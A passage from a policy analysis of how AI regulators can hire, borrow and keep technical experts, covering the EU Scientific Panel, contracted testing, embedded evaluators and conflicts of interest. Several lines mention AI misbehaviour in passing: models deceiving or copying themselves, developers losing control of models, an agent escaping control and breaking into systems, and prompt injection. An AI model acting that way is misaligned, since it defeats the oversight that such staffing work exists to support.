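If budgets, rules and politics explain much of the American shortage, legislators can help reduce it. Mahmood proposes that Congress create a hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts", modelled on one the Pentagon already has. Each agency head or chief AI officer could hire up to 20 experts outside the normal federal hiring rules and pay them above the usual range. At a body the size of CAISSI, 20 experts could make up half the staff.

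Mahmood also suggests giving the Tech Force $50 million to cover a third of each participant's salary, because agencies now have to pay all of it themselves. For 1,000 people, that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. The subsidy would lower agencies' costs but wouldn't make the jobs more attractive to technologists. OPM could raise salaries for certain AI posts without waiting for Congress by extending "critical position pay", which can exceed the normal maximum, to them.

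CAISSI lost two directors in four months, which neither higher pay nor faster hiring would have prevented. As of March 2026, the centre had no founding law. Mahmood wants Congress to write its mission into statute and increase its funding, partly to protect it from political turnover. Congress would then have to decide how much flexibility to give up to create a workplace that experts trust.

A new hiring power would achieve little without more money. If CAISSI hired its full allowance of 20 experts and paid each the median industry salary of $500,000, their salaries would take up its entire annual budget of $10 million.

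## Borrowing and sharing expertise

CAISSI can probably afford only about 40 people, and an agency of 12 has to leave several specialisms uncovered. Both can use experts who work for someone else, such as another agency, a university, a contractor or a foreign government. Borrowing avoids many of the obstacles to hiring, because a professor who advises ten days a year doesn't have to give up a salary or move house. But the agency then relies on people whose income comes from another employer and who may be more loyal to that employer.

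### One central pool or experts in every regulator

A government can start by sharing the experts it already has. In 2014 the American law professor Ryan Calo proposed a new advisory body in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. Separate agencies were dealing with driverless cars, drones and surgical robots, and each had to learn about much the same technology by itself. Calo's commission would have advised agencies, legislators and courts, and would have made no rules of its own, at least at first. He also expected a specialised body to attract technologists who would otherwise avoid government work. American road safety officials had lacked the expertise they needed in 2010, when they had to ask NASA engineers for a study, which took ten months, of whether faulty electronics were making Toyota cars speed up by themselves.

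Pooling works best for skills that each regulator needs only occasionally. Suppose ten sector regulators each need someone who can test language models on 10% of working days. If each hires its own specialist, each specialist will spend nine days out of ten on other work. A central pool of three would meet the demand on about 99% of days, provided the regulators' needs are unrelated. If each regulator needed a specialist on half of all days, the pool would need eight people to do as well, only two fewer than if each regulator hired its own.

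The regulators will sometimes need help for the same reason, though. When a developer releases a new model, hospitals, banks and schools may all start using it in the same month, and all ten regulators would then ask the pool for experts at once.

Britain left AI to its existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked them to apply five common principles in their own sectors, and in February 2024 it set aside £10 million to improve their AI skills. If ten regulators shared that equally, each could employ about six specialists for one year at £150,000 each. Sector experts know things that a central tester would miss. A medicines regulator, for example, knows that busy nurses ignore an alarm that goes off too often, so an accurate diagnostic tool may still do harm. But the same regulator may have nobody who can tell whether an update to the underlying model has changed how the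 tool behaves.

The EU combines the two approaches. It has a central AI Office and national authorities, and the national authorities can ask for outside scientists when a case is too technical for them. They may need to ask often, because a poor country can have the legal duty to supervise AI without the means to do it. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, said in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

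A sensible division would keep rare skills, such as testing frontier models, in the central body and common ones in each sector regulator. Each regulator would still need at least one person who knows when to ask for help and can understand the answer.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office and national authorities, is the largest formal arrangement for borrowing AI experts. The European Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel started work two months before the AI Office gained its main enforcement powers. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

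Applicants needed a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as a record of influential research on AI or its effects. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also required expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have
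- methods of risk assessment
- safeguards and other ways of reducing risk
- misuse and other risks from deployment, such as CBRN weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- hacking with the help of AI
- developers' own security, including the theft of models
- risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or copying itself
- measuring the computing power used in training

These fields follow the AI Office's duties much more closely than Scherer's eight academic disciplines do. Economists and lawyers can qualify through the first field, which includes economic impact analysis and assessments of fundamental rights.

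At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, the three European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries in the European Economic Area. The European Commission must appoint at least one person from each of these countries that has a suitable applicant, and no more than three from any of them. On its published list, 49 of the 60 members come from these countries, one more than the minimum. Seven countries, including France and Germany, have reached the limit of three. The other 11 members include the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. The AI Office could not have hired any of the 11 as staff unless they were also EU citizens.

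Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or have any contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. People who used to work for a developer can still be members. Miles Brundage, for example, worked on policy at OpenAI. Another of the independent advisers, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

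The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. For each task, the Commission can appoint one member to lead the work and two to contribute. It pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. When a national authority asks for help, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

The panel can also act without being asked. If a majority of its members (at least 31) agree, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. A member leading a task can ask the office to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel (20 members) support the request. The office can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or too broad.

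The confidentiality rules make it harder to agree on an alert. Only the three people assigned to a task may see the documents a developer hands over, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who have not seen them. Those members would have to trust their colleagues or rely on public evidence. The Commission also does not pay members for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

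The panel also supplies little labour for its size. If each of its sixty experts gives ten days a year, they work 600 days in total, about as many as three full-time employees. The panel is therefore better suited to questions that need a few days of highly specialised thought, such as whether a new test measures what it should. It can also respond to unexpected developments. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, on whether people can still monitor models' reasoning, and on AI systems that improve themselves. An agency with only its own staff would have struggled to assemble so many specialists on those subjects.

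### Contractors

A contractor can supply a whole team for a few years, including people an agency could never keep busy full time. In 2025 the AI Office offered €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety and divided the work into six lots, or separate contracts, that different suppliers can win. Five each cover one type of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. The last category includes damage to democratic processes, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The sixth pays for software the office can use to run many different tests on models and agents.

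The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets similar tasks for the five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen, develop tests and reporting templates, and then monitor for new risks. Dividing the work by risk lets a biosecurity group bid without knowing anything about hacking. But contractors could miss a danger that combines two risks, such as an agent that escapes its developer's control and then breaks into other systems, so the AI Office needs someone of its own to notice such dangers.

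A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add more expertise in threats and in engineering evaluations, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The office thus gets help from six organisations, some of them American, without having to apply its citizenship rule to each employee. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) describes the consultancy's part in the sociotechnical lot.

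Contracting was hardly faster than hiring. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and FAR.AI announced that it had been selected more than five months later, on 2 February 2026. The contracts are also small. If the six lots are equal in size and each lasts three years, as FAR.AI's does, each is worth about €500,000 a year, enough for about three specialists at €150,000 each. The CBRN consortium has to split that among six organisations.

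Britain has planned to buy similar help. UK AISI's parent department, DSIT, told suppliers it was considering a £19.5 million agreement for frontier model evaluations, computer code and studies with human participants. The agreement would cover three years, according to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. Its average yearly cost would be about a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget.

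An agency can even hire a contractor to employ its experts. UK AISI organises the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by specialists from many countries. In *International Resource* (2025), DSIT sought an organisation to find, employ and pay these specialists. The institute therefore doesn't have to put a foreign professor through civil service recruitment for a few months of writing. But if an agency uses this method for its permanent work, the contractor will know the experts better than the agency does and can take them elsewhere when the contract ends.

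A contract also needs a clear description of the work, which is difficult when nobody has settled the methods. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that outside audits would rely on methods "that do not yet exist". FAR.AI's contract deals with this by paying for help developing the methods. The consortium will also propose thresholds for how much risk is too much. That is close to making the regulator's decision for it, so the AI Office needs staff who can reject a threshold and explain why.

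The same few people also fill several roles. FAR.AI works on the manipulation lot as a subcontractor, and one of its founders, Adam Gleave, sits on the Scientific Panel. FAR.AI is not a developer, and the rules don't forbid the overlap. Still, it would make little sense for Gleave to advise the AI Office on the quality of FAR.AI's tests. The regulation partly covers such cases. Before the Commission asks a panel member to evaluate a model, it has to check whether the job would compromise the member's existing work for the panel.

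### Secondments and joint testing

On a secondment, an expert works for the agency for a while and then returns to their usual employer. The European Commission takes seconded officials from national governments, which keep paying their salaries. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four. Secondments suit people who would never resign from a permanent post. They also spread knowledge, since a national official who spends two years at the Commission's AI Office will go home knowing how it tests models. But a country with only two AI specialists loses half its expertise while one is away.

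Joint testing lets countries share results without moving people. Before two developers released new models in late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes each tested the models with their own methods, then compared findings. If two teams using different tests reach the same result, a regulator can be more confident that the result does not come from a mistake in one team's setup.

A country with few specialists can contribute language skills that larger countries lack. The international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten founding members included Kenya and Singapore, published the results of a joint exercise in 2025 that tested models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. On average, the models' safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. An institute in London or Washington would need native speakers to judge a model's answers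 in Kiswahili, and Kenya could easily supply them. In return, Kenya gets tested methods that it could not have developed alone.

Joint testing leaves the smaller partner dependent on others for access to unreleased models. Developers give confidential access to particular institutes, which may not be free to share everything they find. Governments can also withdraw cooperation. Lutnick's order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models and made no public exception for allied governments' testers. A small state can use a partner's evaluation to decide what to look for, but it should keep enough expertise to test the finished product in its own language and conditions.

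### Private regulators and the industry's own body

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to create a market in regulation. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that a government decide what results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the regulators' results and take away the licences of those that failed.

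The proposal addresses the shortage of experts because private regulators could match industry pay and would pass the cost on to the companies they regulate. They would also have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, because developers would prefer a regulator that met the government's standard with less disruption. The government would need fewer AI specialists, though it would still need some to judge the regulators.

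Private regulators are hard to judge by results when the harm is rare. Suppose the government allows each developer a 1% chance of a catastrophic incident per year, and one private regulator oversees five developers whose real risk is 2% each. There would be a 36% chance that none of the five had an incident in ten years (0.98⁵⁰), so the regulator could keep its licence for a decade while allowing twice the permitted risk. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods as well, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to do without. The market would also be small, and a private regulator with five clients would lose a fifth of its income if one of them moved to a more lenient competitor.

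In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That plan stalled. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of a new White House task force might let industry leaders create such an organisation.

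*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce the standards. It could also run its own tests. Li (2026) reports on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that some of the people planning it think the government's testing centre lacks the resources for the job, and that Meta and many developers of open models are unlikely to be in the first round of evaluations.

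The comparison with FINRA leaves out an important feature, government supervision. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has its own experts and must approve most of FINRA's rules. The AI companies' body would have no such supervisor. In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Writing technical standards seems a reasonable part of that role, since companies know best which tests are practical, but deciding whether a competitor's model is too dangerous to release does not.

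Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September that commits each to an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House task force later gave developers until 31 December to hire the auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). These firms will compete with the government for the same specialists, and can pay them more.

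### Government evaluators inside companies

According to Hashim and colleagues, the early December 2026 draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, had published a shorter outline of the bill on 19 November. Don Beyer, one of the three, said then that they were still seeking advice on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

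An evaluator working on a developer's premises can see a model during training and hear engineers discuss problems that never appear in a formal report. Outsiders also acquire interactional expertise through such conversations, so the job would teach officials things they couldn't learn in their own offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It usually assigns at least two to a site, and moves them on after seven years at most.

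Familiarity can also make inspectors too trusting. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners inside the largest banks. In a 2009 review for the New York Fed, the finance professor David Beim found that its staff had become too deferential, and one person told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Seven years at one AI company would therefore be far too long. But an evaluator who needs six months to learn how a developer works and moves on after twelve would spend half the posting learning. Postings of eighteen months to two years seem a better compromise, with a second evaluator who starts at a different time.

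The plan would require ten evaluators, two at each of five developers, which is a quarter of the staff CAISSI can probably afford. The evaluators would also need colleagues elsewhere to check their conclusions, preferably people who don't spend time with the company's engineers.

### When the experts depend on the companies

All these arrangements draw on a small group of people, many of whom rely on the developers for their work. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Academics often need companies' computing power, which influences the questions they ask. An expert with no current connection to a company may still hope for a job there.

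There is little direct evidence on whether such ties have affected AI regulators. In 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying argued that large technology companies had weakened the EU's Code of Practice through privileged access to the drafting process. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission replied that all participants had equal opportunities. Even if the groups are right, their complaint is about lobbying, which can influence officials with no ties to the industry.

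In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might have hoped to work. The extra patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

But hoping for a private job can also make an official stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that, on the whole, those who later left for private firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, probably to show how good they were. Their future employers were mostly law firms, which value a tough opponent. An AI evaluator's most likely employer is a developer, so the patent examiners are the closer comparison. The risk is probably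 greatest when officials have a lot of discretion and nobody checks their work, because leniency is then hard to see.

The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some factories to a different system. These factories got auditors chosen at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

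This result is directly relevant to the American plans. Under the bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would stop a company from paying extra for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still fear losing next year's contract after an unfavourable one. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund and for the government to assign evaluators and pay them from it. In an open letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), FAR.AI and other signatories ask for audits that are both mandatory and independent. FAR.AI might well gain work from such a law, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

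Stricter rules on conflicts of interest leave fewer candidates. In an invented example, an agency has found 100 suitable experts. Of these, 45 work for developers, 15 others have developer contracts or grants, and another 15 left a developer within the past two years.

| Rule | Experts left |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody who works for a developer | 55 |
| Also nobody with a developer's contract or grant | 40 |
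| Also nobody who left a developer in the past two years | 25 |
| Also a one-year ban on joining a developer afterwards, which two in five refuse | 15 |

If one in ten experts knows how to test agents, the agency has about four such experts to choose from under the second rule, which resembles the EU panel's, and one or two under the last rule.

The first two rules are justified, despite their drawbacks, for anyone who advises on a particular company's model. The third is harder to justify because it excludes the people with the freshest knowledge of how developers train and test models. An agency could instead hire them and keep them off cases involving their former employer. The ban on joining a developer afterwards addresses the problem found among patent examiners, and the agency could make it easier to accept by paying part of the person's salary for that year. For advice on general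 methods, where no single company gains much, publishing the expert's interests may be enough.

### What the agency has to keep

An agency can hire contractors to run tests, but it needs its own staff to decide what to test. A contractor that writes the specification for the next contract will tend to ask for what it already sells. The agency also has to decide what counts as an unacceptable result before it sees the results. It has to make the final decision itself, because its officials must defend that decision in court.

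Five people are probably the minimum for this work:

- two evaluators who can run a model and repeat a contractor's tests, so that one is available when the other is away or has a conflict of interest
- a risk specialist who can turn a legal duty into a question that an outsider can answer
- a lawyer who can say what evidence a decision would require
- a contract manager who also keeps the record of everyone's interests

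The five could not assess a frontier model alone, but they could commission an assessment and find many of its faults if the contract gave them the contractor's code, full records and access to the same version of the model. Without these, they would have only the contractor's summary.

The evaluators also wouldn't have to repeat every test. Suppose a contractor delivers 200 test results, 20 of them wrong. If the evaluators rerun 20 of the tests at random, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If only 10 results are wrong, the chance falls to 66%, and they would need to rerun about 50 tests to have a 95% chance. As in Gujarat, the contractor should know in advance that someone will check, but not which results. Random checks won't reveal a test the contractor never ran, so the risk specialist has to compare the results with the original question and look for what is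 missing.

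## Noticing that the field has moved and changing the staff mix

An agency's core staff can check a contractor's work only if they understand the systems the contractor tested. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have changed their main way of building systems several times, at shorter and shorter intervals. Each change has made some specialists more useful to an overseer and others less useful.

### From hand-written rules to agents

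*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes how researchers in the 1950s tried to make computers reason with symbols and logic. People wrote the rules by hand, so philosophy, linguistics and psychology were all useful. In the 1980s researchers turned to expert systems, which stored the rules of thumb of specialists such as doctors, so practitioners became more important and general theories of reasoning less so. An official could have checked a medical system by reading its rules with another doctor.

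Statistical learning, a form of machine learning, then replaced many of the hand-written rules. Electrical engineers brought these methods into speech processing in the 1980s, according to *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023). The field needed more statisticians and engineers and fewer linguists. Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech research, reputedly joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Checking a system now meant examining its data and error rates.

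Deep learning became the dominant approach to AI in the 2010s. It uses neural networks with many layers, which learn abstract patterns from images, sound or text without being told what to look for. Many of the ideas dated from the 1950s and 1980s, but they needed more data and faster chips, including some designed for video games. Specialists in mathematics and large-scale computing became more important. In Klinger and colleagues' data, the share of symbolic methods fell, and the share of statistical methods other than deep learning fell slightly from the mid-2010s. Security research grew, partly because people had learned to fool neural networks on purpose.

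Research on large language models then grew very suddenly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, taking the share of all papers from under 4% to about 19%. Researchers who specialised in a single language task became less prominent. At the main language-processing conference, papers on neural machine translation peaked in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. By 2024, over 60% of papers at such conferences concerned large language models, according to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025).

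The newest shift is to agents and to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, and papers on agents rose to more than 150. The shift has boosted reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, though that field had already been growing steadily for years (from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025). Software engineers and security experts also matter more, because an agent acts through other people's software. It is too early to say which disciplines will matter less.

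A change in how developers improve models can also make a rule out of date. Under the EU AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But a reasoning model can improve by doing more calculations when it answers, and those don't count toward the threshold. An official who knew only how to check training totals could miss the improvement.

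### What citations and publications show

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces which fields AI researchers have cited since 1950. Early researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. Rahwan, a co-author, adds in *evolution of AI* that the field has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

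Wahle and colleagues found the same in language processing, using 3.1 million citations. The share going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Linguistics' share of the remaining citations fell from 60% in 2000 to 27% in 2020, largely because mathematics grew. To measure diversity, they squared each field's share, added the squares and subtracted the sum from 1. A discipline that cited only one field would score 0, and one that divided its citations equally between two would score 0.5. Language processing's score fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

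Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, at least partly disagree with Wahle and colleagues. In 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024, they found that the range of disciplines AI researchers cite had hardly changed, and that about 30% of machine learning's citations went to statistical subjects. Their data start 20 years later and they classify papers differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Their classification also looks rough, since it lists aerospace engineering as one of the main sources for computer vision. Even so, their findings are a good reason not to conclude that regulators no longer need statisticians.

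Researchers have also measured whether AI research is concentrating on fewer topics. Klinger and colleagues found that topic diversity grew strongly after 2012 but stagnated from 2017, and that research involving companies was narrower than the rest. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that topic diversity fell almost linearly across computer science as a whole but stayed flat in mathematics and physics. Narrowing should make hiring easier because more experts know the same methods, but if most have trained on one approach, an agency will struggle to find people who understand the next one.

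An agency needs people such as virologists and psychologists to judge harm, and AI research is not producing many of them. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, searched about 100,000 technical papers for sentences on ethical or social concerns. In 2014, teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, wrote 25.7% of these sentences. By 2024, such teams wrote 3.8%, and teams made up only of computer scientists wrote 71.2%. The method classifies authors by their earlier publications, so it may count a sociologist who has long written with engineers as a computer scientist. Even so, an agency that copied the field's mix would hire almost nobody who had run an experiment on people.

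### The EU's calls of 2024 and 2026

The European Commission first advertised for AI Office technology specialists in March 2024, and its July 2026 call shows how much its needs had changed. The 2024 column is based on summaries in ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024) and on artificialintelligenceact.eu. These summaries may leave out details.

| | March 2024 | July 2026 |
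| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology specialists | One broad profile | Ten sub-profiles |
| Background | Master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant subject, plus a year's technical experience | No degree subject named for technology specialists |
| Testing and red-teaming | An advantage | Central to the AI safety sub-profile |
| Agents | Not mentioned | Listed under machine learning |
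| Effects on people | Bias and misinformation, as an advantage | A sub-profile for people who run experiments and surveys |
| Forecasting | Not mentioned | A sub-profile |

Some of these changes reflect developments in the field. The European Commission now asks for experience with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Prompt injection became a serious problem once agents started reading web pages and emails for their users.

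Other changes come from the law. In March 2024 the AI Act was not yet in force and the Code of Practice did not exist, so the office had little use for auditors or for specialists in the Code's four risks. The office has also had two years to learn which experts it lacked. The calls therefore can't show how much the technology alone would have changed the staff mix.

Papers on agents were already multiplying in 2024, but the Commission will not fill the posts it advertised in July 2026 until 2027. Unless the office has retrained existing staff in the meantime, its agent specialists will arrive two or three years after researchers turned to the subject.

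### Britain's change of remit

Politicians can change an agency's staff mix even if the technology stays the same. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025).

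People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", The Independent reported, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in Fortune (2025) that it had focused on security from the start. But when Rishi Sunak set up the institute as prime minister in 2023, he promised it would explore "all the risks", including bias and misinformation. The critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

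Changes in the field can't explain this shift, because models did not become less biased in February 2025. The institute kept its social scientists, but a specialist in discrimination would have had less reason to stay. If a later government wants that work back, the institute will have to hire for it again. Keeping one person who follows a subject the agency has dropped would cost little and let the agency restart the work much more quickly.

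### Two electrical engineers

The Toyota unintended-acceleration case showed publicly that the staff mix at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, was out of date. Electronics controlled more and more of a car, including the throttle. NHTSA blamed sticky pedals for the acceleration, while consumers blamed the electronics. The agency then had two electrical engineers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles*, and members of Congress asked whether it had enough expertise in electronics and software.

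The engineers NHTSA borrowed from NASA to study the problem knew about computer-controlled electronics, electromagnetic interference and software integrity, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). David Strickland, who ran NHTSA at the time, later said in E&E News' *Is Nixon-era safety agency ready for robocars?* that NASA was used to handling massive amounts of code and analysing how systems fail.

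In February 2011 the study reported no electronic cause, which supported the agency's original judgement. But the agency had needed another organisation to show that it was right, and many people remained unconvinced. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had long criticised the agency, objected that NASA and NHTSA had not brought in independent experts on engine management and so could not challenge what Toyota and its consultants told them. The consultancy had its own theory to defend, but its objection is reasonable, because an agency without electronics experts may not know which kind to borrow.

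The agency then came under pressure to build up its own staff. Auditors recommended a formal training programme, and Strickland largely agreed with their findings, according to The Truth About Cars' *Inspector General* (2011). HuffPost's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Needs More Electronics Expertise, Report Says* described a later report that still found the agency short of electronics expertise. When carmakers moved on to self-driving cars, safety groups worried that the agency was falling behind again.

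Car electronics spread over decades, and NHTSA still had only two people in that field, but an AI agency has less time to adapt. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If an agency takes six months to hire a specialist in a new AI ability, open models may have that ability before the specialist starts work.

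### How quickly technical knowledge dates

Nobody has measured how fast AI expertise goes out of date, but economists have studied technical skills in general. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used American job adverts from 2007 to 2019 to track changes in the skills employers wanted. In their model, workers learn new skills on the job while their old ones lose value. Graduates in subjects such as computer science start with a large earnings advantage that shrinks quickly, and many move to slower-changing occupations as they gain experience. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, estimated that the earnings advantage from applied technical degrees falls by more than half within ten years.

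Earnings are an indirect measure of knowledge, because other graduates' pay also rises with experience. The data also end before large language models became important. Ten years is therefore probably too slow a pace for AI, so the table below also includes two faster ones. The figures are based on the assumptions that a person's specialist knowledge is either current or out of date, and that it goes out of date at the same constant rate in every specialism. The last column shows how many people an agency would have to retrain or replace each year to keep 32 of its 40 specialists (80%) current.

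| Half of specialist knowledge dates in | Current after one year | Current after six years | People to retrain or replace each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 63% | 6% | 12 |
| 3 years | 79% | 25% | 7 |
| 10 years | 93% | 66% | 2 |

In the middle row, 21% of the 32 current specialists, or about seven people, fall behind in a year. If retraining takes three months each, it takes 21 months of staff time, or slightly under two full-time posts. An agency of 40 can spare that time if it budgets for it. Otherwise, urgent cases will take priority over training every month.

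The constant rate is the weakest assumption. Khanbayov and Kurban found that large topics often arrive in jumps, so an agency may need to retrain nobody one year and twenty people the next. Specialist knowledge also goes out of date at different speeds. A statistician's knowledge of how to design a trial will still be useful in ten years, while a tester's methods for getting around one developer's safeguards may stop working after the next release.

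### Signals worth watching

An agency needs some warning of changes in the field, because hiring and training take time. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether publications provide it. They flagged a topic as likely to surge if it was new, growing fast, present at several conferences and still fairly small. They set these criteria using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics had at least tripled by 2025.

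| | Tripled | Did not triple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The method flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled, but only 27% of all the topics it flagged tripled, which is twice the success rate of picking topics at random. One of the topics it missed was interpretability, which AI regulators now recruit for. The test was also easier than it looks, because the total number of papers grew 2.3-fold over the same period, so a topic could triple by increasing its share of the field by only about a third.

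The method's signal is wrong three times out of four, which makes it too unreliable to justify hiring but good enough for choosing what someone should spend a week reading about. In 2025 it flagged 126 topics, including reasoning and agents. The topics the method was based on took about two years on average to go from their first appearance to a surge, which is enough time for even a slow agency to recruit if it starts when a topic first looks important.

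Companies' research was more influential than universities' in Klinger and colleagues' data, and it is probably a better guide to the next products. But Frank notes in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that social scientists are less likely to cite work by industry researchers. Specialists in one branch of AI may also miss changes in another. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that researchers in language, vision and machine learning each cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times more than chance would predict. An agency can therefore ask each specialist to follow one subject outside their own and report on it every few months.

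Developers don't publish everything, so an agency should also watch its own cases, for example by recording each one in which its staff needed outside help to answer a technical question. Small changes in the number of such cases mean little. If staff normally need help in 10% of cases, a batch of 30 would include five or more such cases by chance about 18% of the time. Nine or more would occur by chance in only about one batch in 500, so a count of nine would be a strong sign that the work had changed.

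### Ways of changing the mix

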